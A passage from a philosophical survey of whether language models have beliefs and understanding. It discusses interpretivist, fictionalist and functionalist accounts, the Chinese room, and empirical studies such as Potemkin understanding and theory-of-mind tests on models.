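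Curry argues that beliefs follow the same pattern. People attribute beliefs to each other in everyday life, and cognitive scientists postulate inner states, also called beliefs, that help to produce behaviour. Philosophers usually assume that these are the same. To show that they can differ, Curry describes a barista, Mo, pouring a coffee for Delia, who warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that it is very hot. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. But Mo has in mind a French roast at 196°F in a stoneware mug made by a local potter. Roger calls any drinking vessel a mug, doesn't know that there are kinds of coffee, and is liable to infer that every cup in the café is full of something hot and scary. The same everyday belief therefore goes with three quite different inner states.

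A functionalist might answer that the three share a more general state, defined by what it leads them to do. Curry replies that someone must then say which of their many dispositions belong to that state. Delia is disposed to blow on her coffee and to sneeze when she puts it next to a vase of daisies, but only the blowing has anything to do with her belief. Curry thinks that how people attribute beliefs determines which dispositions belong.

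For the opposite direction, Curry adapts a story of Dennett's about Ella, a woman who feels no joy and says she wants to die. Brown takes her at her word and concludes that she believes she ought to kill herself. Jones is convinced that evolution has made this belief impossible, so he concludes that she is confused about what she believes. Curry stipulates that both men know all of Ella's dispositions and predict her behaviour equally well. Her inner state is the same whoever interprets her, yet according to Curry she believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones. He concludes that everyday beliefs, like perceived colours, are relations. On his view, to believe something is to have a pattern of dispositions that an attributor would recognize as that belief.

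The Ella case will not persuade everyone. Dennett would say there is no fact about which belief she has, and Davidson held that interpreters who know the same facts cannot rationally disagree. Curry points out that neither response makes the answer depend on Ella's inner workings. But a reader may think that Jones has a bad theory, and that someone with Ella's dispositions has the belief whether or not he recognizes it.

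The café case also leaves open a less radical conclusion, that people's practices might determine which patterns of behaviour count as believing that the coffee is hot, while Roger has such a pattern independently of anyone's practices. Similarly, astronomers decided in 2006 that Pluto would not count as a planet, but its size and orbit did not depend on their decision. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whom Curry criticizes, hold a view of this kind about belief. Curry gives good reasons not to identify everyday beliefs with one particular inner mechanism, but he needs a further argument to show that these beliefs are relations to attributors.

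### From believing to understanding

Some of this carries over to understanding. Two people can both understand why the Moon keeps one face towards the Earth even if one thinks in equations and the other pictures a dancer circling a partner. A schoolteacher and an astronomer also differ on how much someone has to grasp to count as understanding it, so the standard for understanding may well be relative to the attributor.

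But understanding, unlike belief, is an achievement. People can believe false things about the Moon, but someone whose explanation of its rotation is badly wrong does not understand it, whatever observers think. In Curry's café, everyone has the same belief about the mug, yet Mo understands coffee and Roger does not. They differ in what they could explain and infer, and the belief they share does not capture that difference.

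People can also fake achievements. A pupil who recites a memorized paragraph about tides can seem to understand it. Beliefs can be faked too. Byrne imagines a man who reaches for what he takes to be an illusory cup because he doesn't want to reveal that he has seen through the trick. An interpreter who knew how he would behave in other circumstances could work out what he really believed. An interpretivist can treat the pupil in the same way, since a pupil who has only memorized the paragraph will fail when the teacher changes the question. On this account, faking understanding means behaving well so far while being disposed to fail elsewhere. A lookup-table machine with a stored answer to every question would not count as faking, because it would never fail. If only behaviour counts, the interpretivist has to accept that the machine understands. The interpretivist can deny this by letting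 the interpreter look inside the machine, but must then say which inner workings matter.

Chatbot training makes faking a practical concern. Curry, drawing on the philosopher Tad Zawidzki, suggests that imitation, teaching and social norms made people's behaviour easier to interpret, and that people who were easy to interpret were more likely to be trusted with food, babies and promises. Training a chatbot on people's rankings of its replies has a similar effect, because it rewards replies that people find sensible. But a parent who trusts someone with a baby will learn whether that person is reliable, whereas a rater may see only one reply. The training can therefore reward a convincing appearance of understanding even if the model would do badly on the next question.

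### The case of Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretivism, which they call interpretationism, to a puzzle about names. They begin with the opposing view that a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because its author did. They argue that even new sentences from a model could inherit their meaning similarly, since both the words and the model's tendency to combine them intelligibly come from human writing.

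Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them under the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the model can't have inherited that reference from people who already used the name for him. A model could similarly draw a new picture with keyboard characters, name its parts and describe them.

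If a person did this, the standard explanation would be that the person intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Anyone who thinks that models have no intentions has to find someone else's intentions to do the work. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- *The people who rated the model's replies in training.* Models without this training can plausibly do the task too.
- *The builders.* Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot produced meaningful names.
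- *The user.* A random process could have generated the prompt.
- *The reader.* This is the most promising candidate, but it is too generous. If frogs evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before a rainy day, English speakers could use it to forecast the weather, but the croak would not be a word.

Other philosophers resist the argument. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to design intention, as its subtitle indicates, while *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that the names mean anything, arguing that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. Lederman and Mahowald themselves claim only that the puzzle provides some evidence that models have attitudes, and it could not support a much stronger claim.

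An interpretivist can say that GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre, provided that this hypothesis is part of a good explanation of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald judge explanations by their accuracy, the range of circumstances in which they make predictions, and how easily people can derive those predictions. For example, "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing. Atomic physics could in principle predict whether a friend will want coffee, but nobody can do the calculation.

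Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, the model will answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Its training data and weights explain these answers, but they are much easier to predict from the hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Attributing a belief can help even when the model makes things up. If it answers without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model contradicted itself whenever anyone asked about Lu, the attribution would no longer predict its answers, and interpretivists would withdraw it.

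### Dropping the observer

Lederman and Mahowald stress that people can be wrong about whether an explanation is good. Someone who had talked to ELIZA for an hour might insist that it had beliefs, but a description of its fixed rules would predict its mistakes better. Goldstein and Lederman defend a view of this kind under the name "objective interpretationism". Going by the summary that Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote, it amounts to this:

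*A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.*

Goldstein compares psychology with geology in a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr. On this view, whether there are tectonic plates depends on whether the best geological theory includes them, which depends on whether they help explain what geologists observe. Nobody concludes that plates are merely "as if" objects. Goldstein thinks that beliefs likewise exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, even if the system has no structured internal representations that correspond to them. In the earlier paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) had examined a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

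Goldstein also treats each conversation with a model as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This gives one answer to the puzzle about GPT-4.5, which fooled most judges with a persona prompt and far fewer without one. If Goldstein is right, the two prompts produce different agents, and we don't have to decide which prompt reveals the mind of the underlying network.

Smolin and Wilder turned the predictive idea into an experiment. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts requested a probability, and others requested a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. If a model has a degree of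 belief about the patient, a single number *z* between 0 and 1 should predict its answers to all 16. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

*log-odds of answering yes = α + β × log-odds of z,*

where α and β are fixed for each prompt. If α is 0 and β is 3, for instance, a degree of belief of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, gives odds of 4³ or 64 to 1 that the model says yes. The larger β is, the more the model behaves as if it says yes whenever its belief passes a threshold.

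Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new patients, players and experiments, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the others. With the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Less capable models were much less predictable. Using two numbers instead of *z* made no detectable difference. They also found that a model's degree of belief changed as it reasoned, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running instance from those of the base model, much as Goldstein suggests.

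This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful concept for predicting what capable models do in such decisions. It does not establish that the models have beliefs, a question Smolin and Wilder set aside. A hospital's risk calculator would easily pass the same test, because everything it displays comes from a single number. Lederman and Mahowald can explain why the calculator still has no beliefs, since its formula is as easy to use as an attribution of beliefs and predicts its output as well. No comparably simple formula is available for a language model.

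The objective version may not be response-dependent at all. The schema requires observers whose responses settle the matter, whereas Goldstein and Lederman's condition mentions only a hypothesis and the actions it predicts. One could add an interpreter who finds the best hypothesis, but she would do no more to settle the matter than the one who reads off beliefs from the string "snow is white". The test of whether all the best-placed judges could be wrong together supports the same conclusion. Everyone who studies a language model could miss the best explanation of its behaviour, just as every geologist could have missed the theory of plates. Defining the ideal interpreter as someone who never misses it would be another "whatever-it-takes" specification. In this respect, objective interpretationism resembles Lewis's project more than Davidson's.

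The observer may still matter, because Lederman and Mahowald count it in an explanation's favour that its predictions are easy to derive, and what is easy depends on who is deriving them. Beings who could calculate the path of every atom in a friend's body would not need the hypothesis that the friend wants coffee. If ease for humans is part of what makes the hypothesis good, then whether the friend has the desire seems to depend on the limits of human calculation. One could avoid this by defining ease as the number of steps in a derivation, which is the same for everyone. Even if human limits do matter, whether a model has a belief would depend on how well people can calculate, and nobody's judgement that it has one would settle the question.

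Dennett's sentence about reliable prediction fits either version, because he does not say who is predicting. But he rejected the relativist idea that having a belief is like having style or talent.

Van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, give people's purposes a larger role. They argue that people attribute understanding and intentions to one another because doing so lets them ignore complicated mechanics and predict behaviour effectively, and they ask when it would make sense to do the same with language models. On this pragmatic approach, a student who wants a reliable tutor and an engineer who wants to find a fault might reasonably answer differently. But an attribution can be useful without being true. The two teachers who disagree about the Moon transcript could therefore agree that it is convenient to say the model understands and still disagree about whether it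 does.

### Quasi-beliefs and make-believe

David Chalmers wants to keep the predictive benefits of interpretivism without taking a position on whether language models really have beliefs. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" that p if people can interpret it as believing that p from its behaviour. Roughly, the interpretation must make sense of what the system does and help to predict it in a wide range of cases. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretivists define belief in the same way, but they offer the definition as a theory of belief, while Chalmers is only stipulating what a new word means. Congdon can therefore say that Claude, Anthropic's model, quasi-believes that animal welfare is important without having to say that it believes anything.

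Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the things people talk to as quasi-agents, which are virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. We can then study what a chatbot will do without first settling the dispute about minds, but the dispute remains. Both teachers could agree that the model quasi-understands the Moon's rotation, but only one would say that it really understands it. DeVita objects that quasi-beliefs are hollow, and that people who rely on them could miss rich states peculiar to AI systems. But Chalmers's definition doesn't rule out such states, so people who use it can still look for them.

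Fictionalists go further and deny that such talk is literally true. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats people's dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, in which the output is literally meaningless but has a meaning within the make-believe. In the same way, a reader can correctly say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without thinking that Holmes exists. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) also treats the character that a chatbot presents as fictional and generated by the model. Its main argument is that those who think the model has the character's mental states cannot explain how training would have produced those states.

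Fictionalism explains how people can be wrong about a character, since a reader who says that Holmes lives in Paris has misread the stories. Its account of abilities is less convincing. Holmes can solve a case because Conan Doyle wrote the solution, but when a chatbot playing an astronomer correctly answers a new question about the Moon, something outside the fiction had to work out the answer. A student who asks the chatbot that question wants to know whether the answer is reliable, and pretending that the astronomer understands the Moon doesn't help the student find out.

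### The charge that interpretivism attributes too much

DeVita argues that interpretivists attribute mental states to systems that have none. One could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to find dust, but DeVita thinks this explanation does not match reality. Words such as "believe" and "know" imply a whole human psychology, about which philosophers and scientists still disagree. People's tendency to attribute mental states probably evolved for dealing with creatures biologically like them, so it may misfire when a machine produces fluent text. DeVita also cites lawsuits over the deaths of people who had trusted chatbots to show that the confusion may have serious consequences.

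The vacuum cleaner is the easiest example to answer. Interpretivists require an interpretation to be coherent and also to predict a thing's behavior better, or more easily, than the alternatives. An account of the cleaner's sensors and program already predicts its behavior well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) shows how a more complex system can differ, using the example of language agents, programs that combine a language model with a stored record of observations and plans. One such agent organized a Valentine's Day party. Unless we attribute to the agent the goal of holding the party, we have little to connect its many conversations that day or to explain why the party gradually took shape.

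DeVita's claim that such descriptions fail to track reality also assumes that a belief is an inner state like those in human brains. Interpretivists deny this, so they will want a separate argument for it. DeVita proposes replacing talk of beliefs with neutral descriptions of how information flows through a system. A "K-state", the counterpart of knowledge, leads from a query, through a store of information, to a correct and unambiguous answer. But an electronic dictionary seems to meet this condition, so the neutral term applies at least as widely as the one it replaces. It is also unclear whether researchers could avoid interpreting behaviour by examining a model's insides. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal activity to beliefs and desires are too fragile unless they are based on behaviour.

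DeVita is right that listeners may infer too much from the word "believes". Lederman and Mahowald try to prevent this by stating that their view allows a system to have beliefs without being conscious or intelligent, and that many philosophers attribute beliefs to spiders and fish. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar distinction, defending everyday practice as a defeasible basis for attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models but recommending more caution about consciousness.

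The unreliability of human mindreading with machines is a bigger problem for interpretivists who still give an observer a role in their theory. Goldstein and Lederman can accept it, because on their view nobody's impressions determine whether a machine has a mind. Dennett's interpreter, as Byrne describes her, uses the same everyday methods as other people, only more carefully. If those methods go wrong when a machine produces fluent text, using them more carefully will not correct the error.

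## Functionalist accounts: understanding as a role that states and abilities play

Like Goldstein and Lederman, functionalists can accept that people are poor judges of mental states when a machine produces fluent text. A pupil who understands why the Moon keeps one face towards the Earth can explain it, infer what we would see if the Moon did not turn, apply the idea to the moons of Jupiter, and spot the mistake when someone says that the far side is always dark. A functionalist says that understanding the topic consists in having enough of these abilities, and having them because of states that play the right roles. The pupil's grasp of the Moon's rotation is such a state because lessons produced it, it combines with what she knows about Jupiter, and it leads her to the right answers. The condition about states rules out abilities with the wrong source, such as those of someone who explains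 and corrects mistakes by repeating what another person says through a hidden earpiece.

On this view, observers detect understanding, and they can be wrong about it. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Alex Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has grasped arithmetic, but then learns that he or she scores at chance on tests set by other instructors. Perhaps the student cheated, or memorized questions that the tutor had reused. The tutor's first opinion was reasonable but probably wrong, and a hundred tutors who relied on the same questions would have made the same mistake. A functionalist can explain the mistake without mentioning the tutors, by saying that the tests covered too few of the abilities that make up a grasp of arithmetic.

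### Expert performance and the lookup table

The simplest functional definition ignores inner states. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) say that a model functionally understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. (This is Ariel Goldstein, not the Simon Goldstein of objective interpretationism.) Conscious understanding, in their terms, also requires subjective experience. They don't say which definition is correct, but they argue that people who disagree about language models often have different definitions in mind. They ask readers to imagine Z, an open-source chatbot that excels on every possible test of language and apparently feels nothing. Readers who think that Z understands have accepted the functional definition.

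This definition implies that chess programs understand chess, which Goldstein and Stanovsky accept, but also that a child who plays fairly well does not. A lower threshold would include the child. The word "functional" is more misleading, because a definition based only on performance is closer to behaviourism than to functionalism.

Nobody could build the lookup-table machine, but if it existed it would satisfy the behavioural definition perfectly. Its answers about our Moon and about Jupiter's moons would be separate entries, so an engineer could change one without affecting the other. In the pupil, the same state produces both answers, so a lesson that corrects one will usually correct the other. A functionalist who cares about inner organization can therefore deny that the table understands. Ned Block concluded more generally that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing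 that produces it.

Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that a Z that relied on memory would fail somewhere, because its finite hardware can store only finitely many texts and a language allows infinitely many. But human experts are finite too, and none could follow a sentence that takes a century to read. A table that covered every conversation short enough to fit in a human lifetime would match the expert wherever the expert could perform.

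The reply is stronger as a claim about evidence. A machine of limited size doesn't have room to store a separate answer to every question, so to answer a vast range of new questions it has to use the same stored information in many answers. Millière and Buckner cite research showing that language models can memorize only a limited amount. Good performance on enough new questions is therefore evidence of the organization that functionalists require, although memorization can still explain success on familiar questions.

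### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein apply a stricter standard than expert performance. They observe that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they check language models for both. They take five conditions on representation from rival theories. The system must have internal states that carry information about the world. These states must help cause the system's behavior and must combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The relations between them must mirror relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The states must also have arisen through some kind of selection, such as evolution or training.

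Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. Much of their evidence comes from inside the networks, but some is behavioural. In one experiment they describe, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples where the 1 lay to the north or the east. GPT-3 could then correctly label positions to the south and west, which suggests that it had already related the four directions to one another and only needed to connect them to the grid.

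The evidence about action is weaker. A model has desires only if its outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. They also allow that the conditions on representation can be met to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

Goldstein and Levinstein's treatment of a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller shows how this approach differs from an observer-based one. A very intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders, though it has never seen anything on land. Then an islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not understand what a catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong opinion about the case, and instead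 check whether the octopus meets their conditions. It carries information about the catapult if it can predict what the islanders will say about it. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on facts about its internal workings that the story leaves out and that people's reactions to the story could not supply.

### Starting from everyday observations

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reach the much stronger conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and they say their argument does not presuppose functionalism. They begin with plain observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They then assume that mental states come in networks, so something that answers questions and makes suggestions also has beliefs and desires.

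Cappelen and Dever argue largely by answering objections. Sceptics often say that a language model is "just" autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player, and that a van Gogh painting is more than plant pigment in oil. A more careful sceptic adds that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. They answer that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the model understands them, and if it does not, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. The sceptic can weaken this dilemma by describing what needs explaining in neutral terms, as which words the model prints after which prompts. But the sceptic must then supply the explanation, and Cappelen and Dever are right that nobody has a complete one.

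They also reject the inference from poor performance to the absence of a mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have minds. Aliens with perfect recall would be unfair to deny that we have minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. This is a good reply to someone who denies that models have any mental life. But it gives less support to the claim that a model understands a particular topic, since a child with a mind may still not understand fractions.

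Grzankowski and colleagues defend everyday attributions more cautiously, as reasonable until some evidence counts against them. Failures like the arithmetic student's are such evidence. A model with a given capacity should succeed at any task for which that capacity is enough, so a failure should make us less confident that the model has it. But this holds only if lacking the capacity is the best explanation of the failure. For example, language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. The mistake may therefore come from this limited input rather than from an inability to count.

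People also fail at things they are able to do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark. In Noam Chomsky's terms, their performance falls short of their competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that comparisons between people and models can be uneven, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials that models do not. A model may also fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns a high probability to the right answer.

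### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that no program could be enough for understanding is John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* retells it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows written rules that tell him which symbols to send back. His replies convince Chinese speakers that he understands the language. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program, however good its answers are.

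Searle explained the illusion of understanding by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought may be about a dog. He held that our thoughts have intrinsic intentionality, which does not depend on how anyone interprets them. A sentence on a page has only observer-relative intentionality, because it is about something only for the people who write and read it. Searle thought the same was true of computers, and wrote that the intentionality they seem to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. He therefore accepted something like a response-dependent account of what computers have, but took this as a reason to deny that it is understanding.

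The classic functionalist answer to Searle is the systems reply, which holds that he is only one part of the system, as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole room, including the rules and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and he would still not understand a word. A functionalist can respond that his head would then contain two sets of states with little connection between them. He would have no idea what the conversation had been about if someone asked him in English, but he would write a detailed answer to the same question in Chinese. His sincere statement in English that he understands nothing is therefore poor evidence about the states that produce the Chinese. This removes Searle's main reason for denying that those states amount to understanding, though it does not prove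 that they do.

Nonzero argues that language models have made Searle's argument obsolete. Searle said that programs have only syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) and no semantics (meaning). A language model places each word in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. On a simplified map with one axis for speed and another for deadliness, "tiger" would be high on both and "rattlesnake" only on deadliness. Models that process images can also identify an apple through a phone's camera.

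This argument is too quick, because Searle could look up the coordinates and do the multiplication with pencil and paper, and he had already answered in 1980 that a camera would merely send more symbols into the room. But the rule book has changed. Searle's was easy to imagine as a gigantic phrase book, which would make the room a lookup table. A language model uses the same stored information about tigers in many different replies, so a functionalist has a better reason to attribute understanding to it than to the phrase book.

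### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the philosophy of language to reach a conclusion like Searle's. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have them. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is, and naturally take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said was still false, because she meant the animal. If so, even well-placed listeners' interpretations do not determine what a speaker's words mean.

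These intentions need not be conscious or easy to put into words. Sita has the right intention if her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even intentions of this kind. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means the animal or the equipment, and that the model learns from training only which tokens tend to occur together.

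Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a chatbot's replies seem meaningful because people automatically read meaning into them. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like Sita's sentence, a passer-by would read it as a sentence about a bat, in effect pretending that a speaker of English had produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that people attribute in this way "ersatz meaning", and they think that a chatbot's replies have no other kind.

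Their claim about "bat" does not fit transformers. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that every occurrence of a token starts with the same vector, but the attention mechanism then adds information from the words before it. "Bat" therefore has a different encoding after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita.

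Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument, which does not depend on the facts about encoding. A community could have a language with the grammar and word patterns of English but completely different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the weights alone cannot determine what the words mean. Many philosophers can accept this, because they think that meaning depends partly on history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, for example, hold that a model can refer to the mathematician Peano because it learned the name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. But a model that keeps using the name as its training texts did seems to be in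 a different position from the aardvark's owner, especially if the intention can be as undemanding as Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow.

The comparison with the ant also leaves out reliability. Nobody learns about bats from the ant's trail, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people gain knowledge from chatbots. Even if readers supplied all the meaning, we would still need to explain why chatbots' replies, read in the natural way, are so often true. A functionalist explains this by saying that states inside the model track facts about bats.

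### Defining a concept and then misusing it

If understanding is a pattern of abilities, researchers can check whether models have the whole pattern or only part of it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start by asking why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept. They represent a way of interpreting a concept as a function that marks each relevant string, such as a poem, as a valid or invalid use of it. People misinterpret concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the human misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone:

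*If a human interpretation agrees with the correct one on every question in the keystone, it is the correct interpretation.*

This may not hold for a language model, which might misunderstand haiku in ways that no human does. A model that answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. They then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could also classify examples of it, produce their own and edit others to fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that it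 didn't. In two further tests on a slightly larger group of models, they asked each model whether its own examples fit the concept, and had it grade its own answers to related questions.

| Test | Published rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognizing its own examples | 0.22 | about 11% |
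| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | about 31% |

The columns differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the failure rate wherever a guess would be right half the time, so that a rate of 1 means performance no better than chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that this inflates the results, and halves all of them. But Mancoridis and colleagues' description of their scaling implies that they never doubled the figures for producing and editing examples.

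The post's other objection is stronger. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the test to people, and students do memorize definitions they cannot apply. The researchers respond only with examples of mistakes they think no human who understood the concept would make. When they also required several correct classifications as well as a definition, the models that met this higher standard did only modestly better on further questions. The study gives good reason not to infer from a correct definition that these models could use a concept, but it does not measure how far they fell short of people. Some failures may resemble the strawberry case, since rhyme depends on sound and a model works with tokens.

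### Do newer models still show the gap?

The models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and even among them, those trained to reason step by step were more consistent. GPT-4o had a published inconsistency rate of 0.64 when recognizing its own examples, compared with 0.03 for o3-mini, though o3-mini did badly at grading its own answers, with a rate of 0.66. *CORE* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics, where GPT-4o restated the Rational Root Theorem correctly but did not use it properly to solve a problem.

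In later tests, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) had models describe and then carry out strategies in a market where sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in up to a third of cases but carried it out only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five conditions it described and carried out the right strategy at the same rate, 25.9 per cent. The paper still reports a gap of 14.8 per cent for that condition, presumably because the model sometimes described the right strategy and then failed to follow it.

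*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is less favorable to recent systems. It gave three leading models evidence about worlds whose invented laws of nature they could not have memorized. In one world, a single rate of decay governed four very different kinds of phenomena. Claude worked out the rule in four of five trials, but no model passed all the stages in any of the 15 trials. Typically, a model stated the law correctly and then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but Mancoridis and colleagues described the same combination of a correct statement and a wrong application.

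Results on altered psychological tests suggest the opposite. In a false-belief test, a character holds a mistaken belief, for instance about what is in a closed bag, and the model has to say what the character thinks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed the original versions but failed after small changes, such as making the bag transparent. Many failures on such altered tests disappeared when researchers spelled out what the change implied, for example that the character could see inside. This suggests that the models often had trouble working out the effects of the physical change, rather than reasoning about beliefs. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering do better on altered tests. In some of these models, however, users cannot switch the reasoning off to see how much it contributes.

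Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) varied the task more systematically in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. A player who can work out what an opponent is thinking should do well against opponents of different sophistication, while a fixed trick should work against only some of them. The researchers compared 2,099 model players with 251 people in two games against computer algorithms. One was rock-paper-scissors, in which models saw arbitrary letters instead of the usual words. Each player had 40 rounds against each of three opponents, which reasoned about the player to different depths. GPT-5 adapted to the more sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

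In the other game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people, but GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek earned significantly less. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 predict the employer's move first, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about what people earned. The prompt may have revealed a competence that GPT-4.1 already had, or it may have supplied a step that GPT-4.1 could not have taken alone. Higher payoffs also don't always indicate better mindreading, since the same prompt raised Gemini's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 even though Gemini predicted the employer's moves worse than chance.

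### Who decides what the role is

Functionalists often mention people in their definitions without making understanding depend on anyone's verdict. Goldstein and Stanovsky's definition refers to human experts, but it compares the machine's performance with theirs, and their opinion of the machine is irrelevant. Explaining is a less obvious case, because a good explanation of the Moon's rotation has to suit its audience, and whether a model can explain well therefore depends partly on how listeners react. But a tester can assess the explanation by giving the listeners new questions about the Moon afterwards, without asking whether they found it good.

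Some tasks can be graded without human judges. Mancoridis and colleagues checked automatically whether a model's example from game theory contained a strictly dominant strategy, a strategy that does better than the alternatives whatever the other players do. For psychological biases, they asked behavioural scientists to label posts from an internet forum. Their labels may be good evidence of which posts show a bias, but it is less clear that any fact apart from such judgements determines which borderline posts show one.

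Functionalists find it hardest to avoid relying on people's judgements when they decide which abilities belong to the role and how reliable those abilities must be. Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" does not seem to show that a model fails to understand what a strawberry is, but failing to produce a rhyme does seem relevant to whether it understands rhyme. We can't tell from the models' behaviour which failure is relevant, so we rely on our sense of what understanding each thing involves.

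A functionalist can treat "understanding" like "planet", so that people's usage determines which role the word refers to, and the facts about a given model determine whether the model fills that role. Alternatively, scientists could identify the role by discovering which abilities occur together because they have a common source. This may work well for people, in whom the ability to define a concept usually accompanies the ability to use it. If language models can have one of these abilities without the other, as these studies suggest, ordinary usage offers little guidance, because people have seldom had to choose between them. Testers can report exactly what such a model can and cannot do, but whether to call that combination of abilities "understanding" may depend on which abilities people decide to require.

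## Mechanistic accounts: understanding as a matter of inner workings

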